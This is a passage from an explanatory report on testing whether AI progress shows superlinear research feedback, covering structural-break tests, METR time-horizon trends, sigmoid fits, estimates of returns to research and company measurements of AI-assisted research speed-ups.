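The tester therefore has to decide in advance how small an elasticity above one would still matter. One way is to consider how long a blow-up would take. At an initial growth rate of 100% a year, a constant elasticity of 1.1 leads to blow-up in ten years, so a tester who cares only about the next decade could set the minimum at 1.1. The alternative is a sequential test, in which the tester keeps collecting data and can eventually detect any fixed elasticity above one, but with no guaranteed date.

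Weak acceleration takes longer to detect, but it also leaves more time before blow-up. With 1% ideas and p = 1.039 instead of 1.39, detection requires about 600 ideas instead of 130 under the cube-root law. Those ideas would take almost three years to arrive, and the model would then still be about 11 years from blow-up.

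## When the data shift: breaks, saturating benchmarks and changing growth

The calculations so far assume that the elasticity is constant throughout the window. But AI progress sometimes changes pace abruptly, for instance when a new training method arrives. A single change of pace can look like superlinear feedback even if the elasticity is 1 before and after.

### One jump in the growth rate

Suppose capability grows by 20% every six months for two years. A new training method then doubles the continuous growth rate, so capability grows by 44% every six months for two more years. Measured every six months, capability is 1.00, 1.20, 1.44, 1.73, 2.07, 2.99, 4.30, 6.19 and 8.92.

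Growth is exponential on each side of the break, so the log-log slope is exactly one for the first four increments and again for the last four. A single line through all eight is steeper, with a slope of 1.47, because the speeds after the break are about twice what the earlier line would predict for their levels and all lie on the right-hand side of the plot.

The ordinary standard error is 0.11 and the critical value is 1.94, so a tester would conclude that feedback is superlinear. The data are exact, so measurement error does not explain this result. The Newey–West standard error is only 0.07, so using it would make the unwarranted conclusion look better supported.

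The tilt is largest when capability grows little within the window. If the growth rate doubles halfway through, and capability rises by a factor F before the break, the pooled slope is roughly 1 + 0.34/log F. If capability had risen 16-fold before the break, instead of doubling as it does here, the slope would be only about 1.12.

A moving window of four increments gives a clearer picture.

| Increments in the window | Slope |
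|---|---|
| First to fourth | 1.00 |
| Second to fifth | 2.07 |
| Third to sixth | 2.00 |
| Fourth to seventh | 1.58 |
| Fifth to eighth | 1.00 |

The slope jumps when the window reaches the break and returns to one once the window has passed it, whereas lasting superlinear feedback would keep the slope above one. Jafari and colleagues describe their rolling-slope tests as robust to measurement error, misspecified models and revised data. With ordinary standard errors and the normal critical value they prescribe, two of these five windows would still give a false positive.

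A power law also fits the broken series quite well. The best-fitting curve has p = 1.46 and typically misses the levels by about 4%, which is less than the error in most capability measurements. This curve reaches infinity a little over two years after the last observation. If growth instead continues at its new rate, capability is about 38 after two years.

### Tests for a break

If the tester knows when the break happened, the simplest remedy is to add a step to the regression:

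log(dI/dt) = log a + p·log I + d·S

S is zero before the break and one after it. In the example, this gives p = 1.00 and d = 0.70, which means the speed doubles at any given level. But capability is also higher after the break, so the step accounts for about three quarters of the variation in log I. Adding the step therefore doubles the standard error of p for a given amount of noise, which makes real acceleration harder to detect.

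The Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, allows the slope to change as well. The tester fits one line to all n increments and then a separate line to each side of the break. If Q₀ is the sum of squared residuals from the single line, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the sums from the separate lines, the test statistic is

F = [(Q₀ − Q₁ − Q₂)/2] / [(Q₁ + Q₂)/(n − 4)]

A large F means separate lines fit much better than a single line. With eight increments, F must exceed 6.94 for a break to be significant at the 5% level.

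This critical value is valid only if the tester chooses the break date for reasons independent of the series. For example, a tester could use 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A tester who picks the date where the chart seems to bend has in effect run many tests and kept the most striking result.

The sup-F test, for which Donald Andrews derived critical values in 1993, accounts for this search. It calculates the statistic at every candidate date, usually leaving out the first and last 15% of the series, and takes the largest value. For a change in one coefficient in a long series, the critical value rises from 3.84 to about 8.7. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended the method to several breaks.

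Rejecting a constant growth rate does not establish a break, because smoothly accelerating growth would also fail the test. The tester still has to compare the broken exponential with a power law, or estimate p separately on each side of the break. Separate estimates have few points and a narrow range of capability to work with. In the example, with noise of 0.3 in log speed, the standard error of the slope is 0.17 for the pooled data, but 0.74 before the break and 0.37 after it. With only four increments after the break, the estimated slope there would have to exceed about 2.1 to be significantly above one.

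### Tests for explosive episodes

Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed a different test to find bubbles in asset prices. Applied to AI, it regresses the growth of capability on its previous level, with y = log I:

y_t − y_(t−1) = α + θ·y_(t−1) + noise

If θ is zero, capability grows exponentially with random shocks. If θ is positive, its growth rate rises with its level, and the series is classified as explosive. That term is misleading here, because the continuous version, dI/dt = I·(α + θ·log I), grows faster than exponentially but, like the I·log I path, never reaches infinity in finite time. The test must use the logarithm of capability, because otherwise it would classify ordinary exponential growth as explosive.

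For each end date, the test runs this regression from every permitted start date and takes the largest t-statistic for θ. An explosive episode begins when that statistic rises above a simulated critical value and ends when it falls back below. The shortest window usually covers a fraction 0.01 + 1.8/√n of the n observations, or about nine when n is 25.

The standard critical values assume a series with almost no steady trend, which is reasonable for many asset prices but not for log capability. In a single window, the usual 5% critical value is about −0.07. With a strong trend, the t-statistic is roughly normal with mean zero, so it exceeds −0.07 more than half the time even if growth is only exponential. A tester would have to simulate new critical values from a series with a realistic trend.

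Even with the right critical values, a break can make the test give a false positive. Over the full two-segment series, θ is 0.13 with a t-statistic of 3.8, so the test would probably indicate an explosive episode although the growth rate only jumped once.

### The faster growth of 2024 and 2025

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has a similar pattern. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist cites Epoch AI's finding that the top score began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models were introduced. Growth was roughly linear before and after. Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 points a year, so the earlier pace was about seven.

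If each pace lasted two years, the pooled slope would be 1.02 on exp(ECI) and about 1.17 on the time-horizon scale, counting five ECI points as one doubling of the time horizon. The evidence against p = 1 would be equally strong and misleading about the feedback on both scales.

The blogger also looks at the companies separately. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and took over the frontier, while Anthropic's kept their old pace until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, perhaps by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at large scale to improve reasoning, and the industry as a whole did not double its pace twice.

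METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the later change using internal data. Progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR estimates that progress in capabilities more broadly has sped up about twofold, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI research assistance is probably the main cause, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

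The shape of the change is also in dispute. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump in capability when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) refits the same chart without the smaller Sonnet models, using a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. This also fits quite well, so the estimated size of the lasting speed-up depends on how much of the rise is treated as a jump.

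The speed-up may have been a single break or part of a continuing acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the speed-up was a single break, AECI should keep rising at its new pace, which dprkay puts at 29 points a year.

A single break would take the pace from about 15 points a year to a steady 29. By a rough calculation, a power law for exp(AECI) with the same averages for the years before and after October 2025 would have the pace rise from about 20 to over 50 points a year during the second year alone, and would reach infinity around May 2027. The comment by nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's progress since its break as roughly linear, which favours a single break, although the data are sparse and noisy. Another six months of measurements at a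 steady 29 points a year would be much stronger evidence for one.

A break could also result from research becoming more productive rather than from AI doing more of it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning. In the power law, that would raise *a*, the constant that sets the overall pace, and leave *p* unchanged.

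### Time horizons and the sigmoid dispute

METR's time horizons have also been growing faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days over the whole record from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These periods overlap, so the three estimates are not independent.

The doubling time is longer in the latest update, from November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports it as about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. METR has changed its tasks since January, so the longer doubling time is not good evidence of a slowdown, but there is also no clear sign that doubling times are still getting shorter.

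In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth might already be levelling off. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises to a ceiling, to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025.

The value of p depends heavily on the choice of curve. For METR's exponential trend, p is 1 throughout. For a sigmoid, p is close to 1 when capability is far below the ceiling, 0 at the inflection point and negative after it. At 80% of the ceiling, for example, p is −3.

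Ge and colleagues' sigmoid had a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But the comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Fitting in minutes gives most of the weight to the newest models, since even a large percentage error on an early model is only a few minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and they present a plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth rather than a refutation of it.

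METR generally responds to logistic fits by saying that it has seen no slowdown. It adds that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR also fitted an exponential and a hyperbola to data for models up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. A simple hyperbola corresponds to p = 2, so this is evidence against very strong acceleration over that period, but not against an elasticity of, for example, 1.2.

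Estimates for later models exceed the sigmoid's ceiling, which is twice its level at the inflection. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, from April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, from August, so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the fit, with an estimate of almost five hours, though its interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February with an estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even the bottom of that interval is above the ceiling. A working week is more than ten times the ceiling.

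Ge and colleagues fitted a second model, in which total capability depends on the product of a base component and a reasoning component, each following its own sigmoid. The base component reaches its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning component on 6 June 2026. The model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then level off.

The second model has fit the data for longer, but the November update is also evidence against it. A sigmoid is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so the reasoning component could at most double total capability after June 2026, and the base component was already flattening. At the latest pace METR measured, capability doubles again within four months. A few more releases at that pace would rule out the model as fitted, but not a later plateau.

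### Saturated and revised measurements

Benchmarks can create apparent breaks. When the best models pass almost every task, scores stop rising even if capability keeps improving, and the measured elasticity falls. A harder benchmark then shows all at once the progress that the old one missed, and the elasticity seems to jump.

Time horizons have no upper limit in principle, but METR can only measure them if it has enough tasks that models fail. Of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end, a gap equal to over a year of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

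The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the update and warn that measurement is getting harder. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Adding more open-ended tasks like these to an index could lower its growth rate even if research feedback hasn't changed.

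Changes to the tasks can also reverse a trend. The next table compares METR's old and new estimates for the same three models.

| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time, GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 188 days | 148 days |
| Doubling time, GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 102 days | 188 days |

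Growth sped up after GPT-5 on the old tasks, so p was above one, but it slowed down on the new tasks, which put p below one. Although the intervals around all these estimates are wide and three models are far too few for a test, the estimates show that changing the tasks can be enough to change the answer.

The long-run trend joins old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to new ones for later models, because METR did not retest any models from before 2023. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35%. If retesting would have lowered GPT-3.5's estimate too, the joined series understates growth between the two models and creates a false acceleration at GPT-4.

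Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, which could have a similar effect. GPT-4's horizon entered this range in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was beyond it by February 2025, at about an hour. Part of the faster growth between those releases may therefore come from measuring difficulty in human time, although this can't explain rapid growth since then.

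Corrections matter most at the end of the series. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. In the new data, lowering only Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% would reduce its gain over GPT-5 from 50% to 20% and more than halve the growth rate between them.

Errors that affect all models equally do much less harm. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor also leaves p unchanged. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks. That bias would be more troublesome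 because it would understate the horizons of the best models by more than those of earlier ones.

Algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure for a different reason. Calculating it requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates for models since 2024 are scarce and uncertain. Suppose a tester infers from benchmark scores that effective compute grows 12-fold a year, assumes that training compute still grows fourfold, and concludes that efficiency grows threefold. If companies had slowed the growth of training compute to twofold, efficiency would be growing sixfold, and the tester would have missed a large acceleration. If training compute had grown faster than assumed, the tester would overstate the growth of efficiency and might find an acceleration that never happened.

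### Growth spurts

Some changes of pace do result from research feedback but are temporary. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce "growth spurts".

Suppose training a model involves two processes whose compute costs add up, and AI can improve only the second. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A satisfies

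1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 1% times that process's share of total cost. As the second process gets cheaper, its share falls, and further improvements to it raise overall efficiency by less and less.

For example, suppose the first process uses one unit of compute and the second uses four, and the efficiency of the second, taken by itself, improves with a constant elasticity of 1.4. By the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the growth rate of overall efficiency rises as long as the second process uses more than 60% of the total compute. Its share reaches 60% when its compute use has fallen from 4 units to 1.5. The total has then halved, from 5 units to 2.5, so overall efficiency has doubled. After that, the growth rate of overall efficiency falls, even though the second process keeps improving faster and faster. Total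 compute can't fall below one unit unless the first process also improves.

A spurt can also end because a component is close to its limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency, so its efficiency can at most double. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures, where checking takes far more.

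A spurt would look like superlinear feedback in a test, and in a sense it would be. A tester could get early warning of its end by measuring the components separately. If nearly all the acceleration comes from one process and that process's share of the cost is shrinking, the spurt is likely to end soon, unless AI also starts speeding up the other process.

Ge and colleagues prove a related result for a model in which several components multiply together. Each component follows a sigmoid, and their inflection points are evenly spaced. Progress is exponential at first, but the growth rate falls each time a component flattens. The growth rate cannot rise unless a new component appears, as reasoning did in 2024.

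### World population and output

Superlinear growth can also last for centuries and then stop. As Li and colleagues describe it, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960, with population inversely proportional to the time remaining until 13 November 2026. This is a power law with p = 2. That date has now passed, and the world population is a little over eight billion.

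On such a curve, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity, so it should have risen from about 1.7% in 1968 to 15% in 2020, but it halved instead.

Someone testing for superlinear feedback in population growth in 1960 would have had 2,000 years of data with no sign of the coming break. For most of history, more people had meant more ideas and more food, which in turn supported more people. The last step failed when families began choosing to have fewer children as incomes and education rose. Population data alone could not have revealed this in advance, but birth rates in richer countries might have.

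Roodman's model of world output adds random shocks to a power law, so it gives a probability distribution for when output becomes infinite instead of a single date. With the estimated elasticity of 1.55, the median date is 2047. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the economy is unstable in the long run, not as a forecast.

Random shocks cannot account for a change in the elasticity itself. World output has risen roughly eightfold since 1960. With p = 1.55, its growth rate should have about tripled, but it fell from around 5% a year in the 1960s to around 3% in recent decades. The model cannot represent a feedback loop that has weakened, so the slowdown can only appear in it as a long run of negative shocks. A model of AI progress with random shocks and a fixed elasticity would have the same limitation.

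## What existing estimates say about AI research feedback

Nobody outside the AI companies has a long enough record to run the direct test with investment held fixed, so researchers mostly estimate each link of the feedback loop separately and multiply the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that requires the product of three links to exceed one: the returns to research (r), the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, and the response of research effort to capability.

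Several estimates of r exist, and studies of how models improve with scale give a rough value for how much capability responds to efficiency. Almost nobody has measured the third quantity needed, which is how much research effort responds to capability.

### Estimates of the returns to research

On a steady growth path, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Writing g_A and g_R for the two growth rates gives

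r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

An estimate of r therefore needs only two growth rates. But their ratio underestimates r if growth is speeding up, so the formula is least reliable when feedback is starting to matter. For example, suppose effort and efficiency both triple in a year, β is one, and the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 20% a year. The ratio is 1, but the true r is about 1.17.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that Erdil and colleagues studied in 2024. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its play, and Erdil and colleagues converted those improvements into the equivalent extra computing time. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A one-sided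 5% test would not reject values up to about 1.08, so the estimate is not significantly below one.

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median was above one in all four, though not significantly. Each field had only a single average growth rate for efficiency, so they used Bayesian inference to update a wide starting range of plausible parameter values on that one number. With so little data, the starting range strongly influences the result, and they could not check whether the equation fits. Epoch AI therefore gives more weight to the chess estimate. For comparison, estimates of r for the whole US economy are around 0.25 to 0.32.

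In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the Bayesian method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. Chan and colleagues list the 90% intervals as 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above one.

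Counting papers leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also point out that data from AI companies leave out academic research. Staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities, so including academic research would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. The output data are also flawed, because they are based on a constant rate of efficiency growth, even though reasoning models may have sped up that growth.

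### Why growing compute matters so much

In a second estimate, Ho and Whitfill measure research effort using OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025 instead of papers. In continuous annual rates, staff grew at 0.85 and compute spending at 1.3. Efficiency grew at 1.1, or about threefold a year. They weight compute at 0.67, based on its share of research spending, so research effort grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15.

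The same data give three very different numbers, depending on how the calculation treats compute.

| Treatment of compute | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, so that staff are the only input | 1.1/0.85 | 1.29 |
| Included as a growing input | 1.1/1.15 | 0.96 |
| Included, then held fixed while AI labour grows | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.32 |

The last row applies to a software-only loop if labour and compute have fixed weights in research. AI then supplies more labour, but labour accounts for only a third of research effort. Ho and Whitfill correct their paper-based estimates for this, which lowers the central values from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the interval for language models falls to about 1.07.

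The correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of this lead to opposite conclusions. The correction would be too large if AI researchers could find good ideas with few experiments, and too small if they needed experiments close to the size of the largest models.

Chan and colleagues raise a related objection. Some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, help much more at large scale than at small scale. Companies found and benefited from these algorithms while training compute was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to research in historical estimates may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with fixed compute.

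Cunningham and colleagues offer a partial reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because their companies were planning such runs. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for different algorithms, and might find them. Historical data can't show how well that search would go, because no leading company has had to try it.

Existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on inference efficiency, or how cheaply models run. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of this drop came from cheaper hardware. Nobody has calculated r for inference efficiency. It could be higher than the estimate for training efficiency, or lower if research effort on inference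 also grew faster.

Some omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pretraining, leaving out later training and better software around the model. They also treat a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of existing ones, although many mediocre researchers may never replace an excellent one. Because there are biases in both directions, and corrections can be as large as a factor of three, the historical data do not establish whether r is above or below one.

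### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues set r to one in their calibration because efficiency and research effort each grew about threefold a year. They measure capability as exp(ECI). A 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency raises this measure by about 6.5%, a figure that comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute.

Let s be the percentage by which 1% more capability raises research effort. The loop sustains its own acceleration if

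1 × 6.5 × s > 1

so s has to exceed 0.154. Each additional ECI point raises the logarithm of exp(ECI) by one, so the logarithm of research effort has to rise by 0.154 per point. The paper rounds this to 15% more research effort. (With compounding, it is nearer 17%.)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, the feedback loop at Anthropic would therefore be strong enough if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made the company's research about 15% more productive.

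To estimate the actual figure, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them four times as productive. Spreading that fourfold rise evenly over the 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or 0.087 per point, which is about 9%.

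Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of 0.56, a little over half the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold uplift over those 16 points.

In an informal note for METR, two of the paper's authors, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about how capability affects the rate of algorithmic progress, and they do not rule out a substantial acceleration.

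### How easily the 9% could change

The fourfold uplift is the weakest number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier METR research had shown that people judge their own gains from AI poorly.

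The two figures also cover different models. Staff reported the fourfold uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point increase ends at Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the uplift per point is smaller.

An uplift on a person's own tasks can also produce a smaller rise in total research effort. If labour has a weight of one third and compute a weight of two thirds, making all labour four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold.

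The calculation could also be too low, because it averages over the whole period. Early coding agents were of little use for AI research, so most of the gain probably came from the latest models. The loop today depends on the effect of the next ECI point. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result.

| Assumption | Rise in research effort per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
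|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 9% | 0.56 |
| The uplift was twofold | 4% | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to labour, a third of research | 3% | 0.19 |
| All of the fourfold uplift came in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.13 |
| r is 1.9 | 9% | 1.07 |

The last two assumptions put the loop above the threshold, but only if the fourfold uplift is real and applies to all of research. If the uplift came in the last eight points but was only twofold, the strength returns to 0.56. On balance, the calibration suggests that the loop is still below the threshold, though one or two better models could close the gap.

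The value of r deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because one of the estimates collected there is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training. With effort tripling each year, that would make r about 2.1 and the strength of the loop 1.18.

These figures can be checked against the recorded growth of ECI. If each 1% increase in efficiency or training compute adds 6.5% to exp(ECI), then growth of tenfold a year in efficiency and 4.5-fold a year in training compute should raise ECI by about 25 points a year. The recorded increase is 14 points a year. If efficiency grew threefold a year instead, with the same growth in compute, the increase would be 17 points, which is much closer.

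This check assumes that training compute grew 4.5-fold, but Cunningham and colleagues call compute estimates for models since 2024 uncertain. If training compute had not grown at all, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year, close to the recorded pace. An r near two therefore fits the index if compute grew much more slowly than outsiders think.

Spending data offer another way to estimate s, without surveys. If a company minimises its costs, s equals γ·S. Here S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, and γ is the exponent that converts capability into extra copies, put earlier at 0.15 to 0.3. If γ is 0.3, the loop reaches the threshold when S is 51%, but if γ is 0.15, it falls just short even when S is 100%.

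If a company spends as much on running AI researchers as on human ones, and twice that amount on experiments, then S is 25% and the strength of the loop is between 0.24 and 0.49. This agrees with the survey-based result, although the range for γ is uncertain.

### Measurements from inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. Before June, its agents' total running time had been less than its staff's total working time. In mid-August, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000.

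These numbers measure how much AI the researchers use, which is closer to S than to s. An agent-workday may produce far more or far less than a person's day. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly too. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

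OpenAI's next report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents complete tasks without human help. EconoTimes reports the main results in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

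Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, so some types of work still have low success rates despite heavy use.

Doubling the success rate does not double the speed of research. If agents did 46% of the hours of work in a project instantly and the other 54% took as long as before, the project would run at most 1.85 times as fast as it would without AI. At 23%, the limit is 1.3, so going from 23% to 46% speeds up the project by about 40%. The same calculation gives a limit of 1.35 for the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision in August. The limit would be higher if AI also helped with the remaining work or made it possible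 to try ideas that people would have had no time for.

Code output has grown much faster. Anthropic reported about eight times as many merged lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that such figures overstate the uplift to research if work other than coding is the bottleneck. If that work originally took half an engineer's time and every project needed a fixed amount of it, even instant coding could only double the number of finished projects. An eightfold rise in code would then mean much of the extra code was worth little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with this analysis.

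Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's pace of progress, measured on Anthropic's version of ECI, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

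According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

This gives a rough second estimate of the missing link. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from training compute, and that this half continued at its old pace. For the overall pace to double, the pace of algorithmic progress must have tripled. If AI caused 80% of that increase, AI alone raised the pace of algorithmic progress 2.6-fold. If λ is one, this requires 2.6 times as much research effort. Spread over the same 16 ECI points as before, that is an increase of about 6% per point, which gives a loop strength of about 0.4.

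This estimate is a useful check on the survey because it doesn't rely on asking staff how productive they feel. But it relies on METR's 80% figure, which is itself a judgement. METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for research acceleration. Anthropic uses that threshold to trigger precautions, and it is different from a loop strength of one.

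Tests run outside the largest companies are less favourable to AI. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them had the highest ECI scores. Epoch AI also found that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but growth in the rest could speed up research even without AI feedback.

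### Where researchers disagree

Chan and colleagues think an explosion is plausible once AI does all the research. If r stays near its historical central estimates and no other bottleneck appears, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The timing is very sensitive to r. With r = 1.1 and β still close to one, the same speedup takes about five years.

They also estimate how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and AI systems used about 500,000 tokens per task on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per task gives about 20 million researcher-days of work per day. This assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, and the true number could be ten times larger or smaller.

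This is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, which concerns current AI. Chan and colleagues accept that current productivity gains are below the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The disagreement is about what would happen to the loop as automation nears completion.

Forethought, a research organisation, has published some of the more confident forecasts. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Its follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Both papers consider a future in which AI research is already fully automated.

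Others expect compute to limit the loop well before then. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out their argument with a formula in which labour and compute are moderate complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.83. With equal weight on the two inputs, unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30, or about 7.6 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

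Even if compute limited the speedup to 30 times, a year's progress would take less than two weeks, so a compute bottleneck could prevent unlimited acceleration and still allow a very large one. The strength of the bottleneck argument also depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. If the elasticity were 0.5, the limit would be two times instead of 30.

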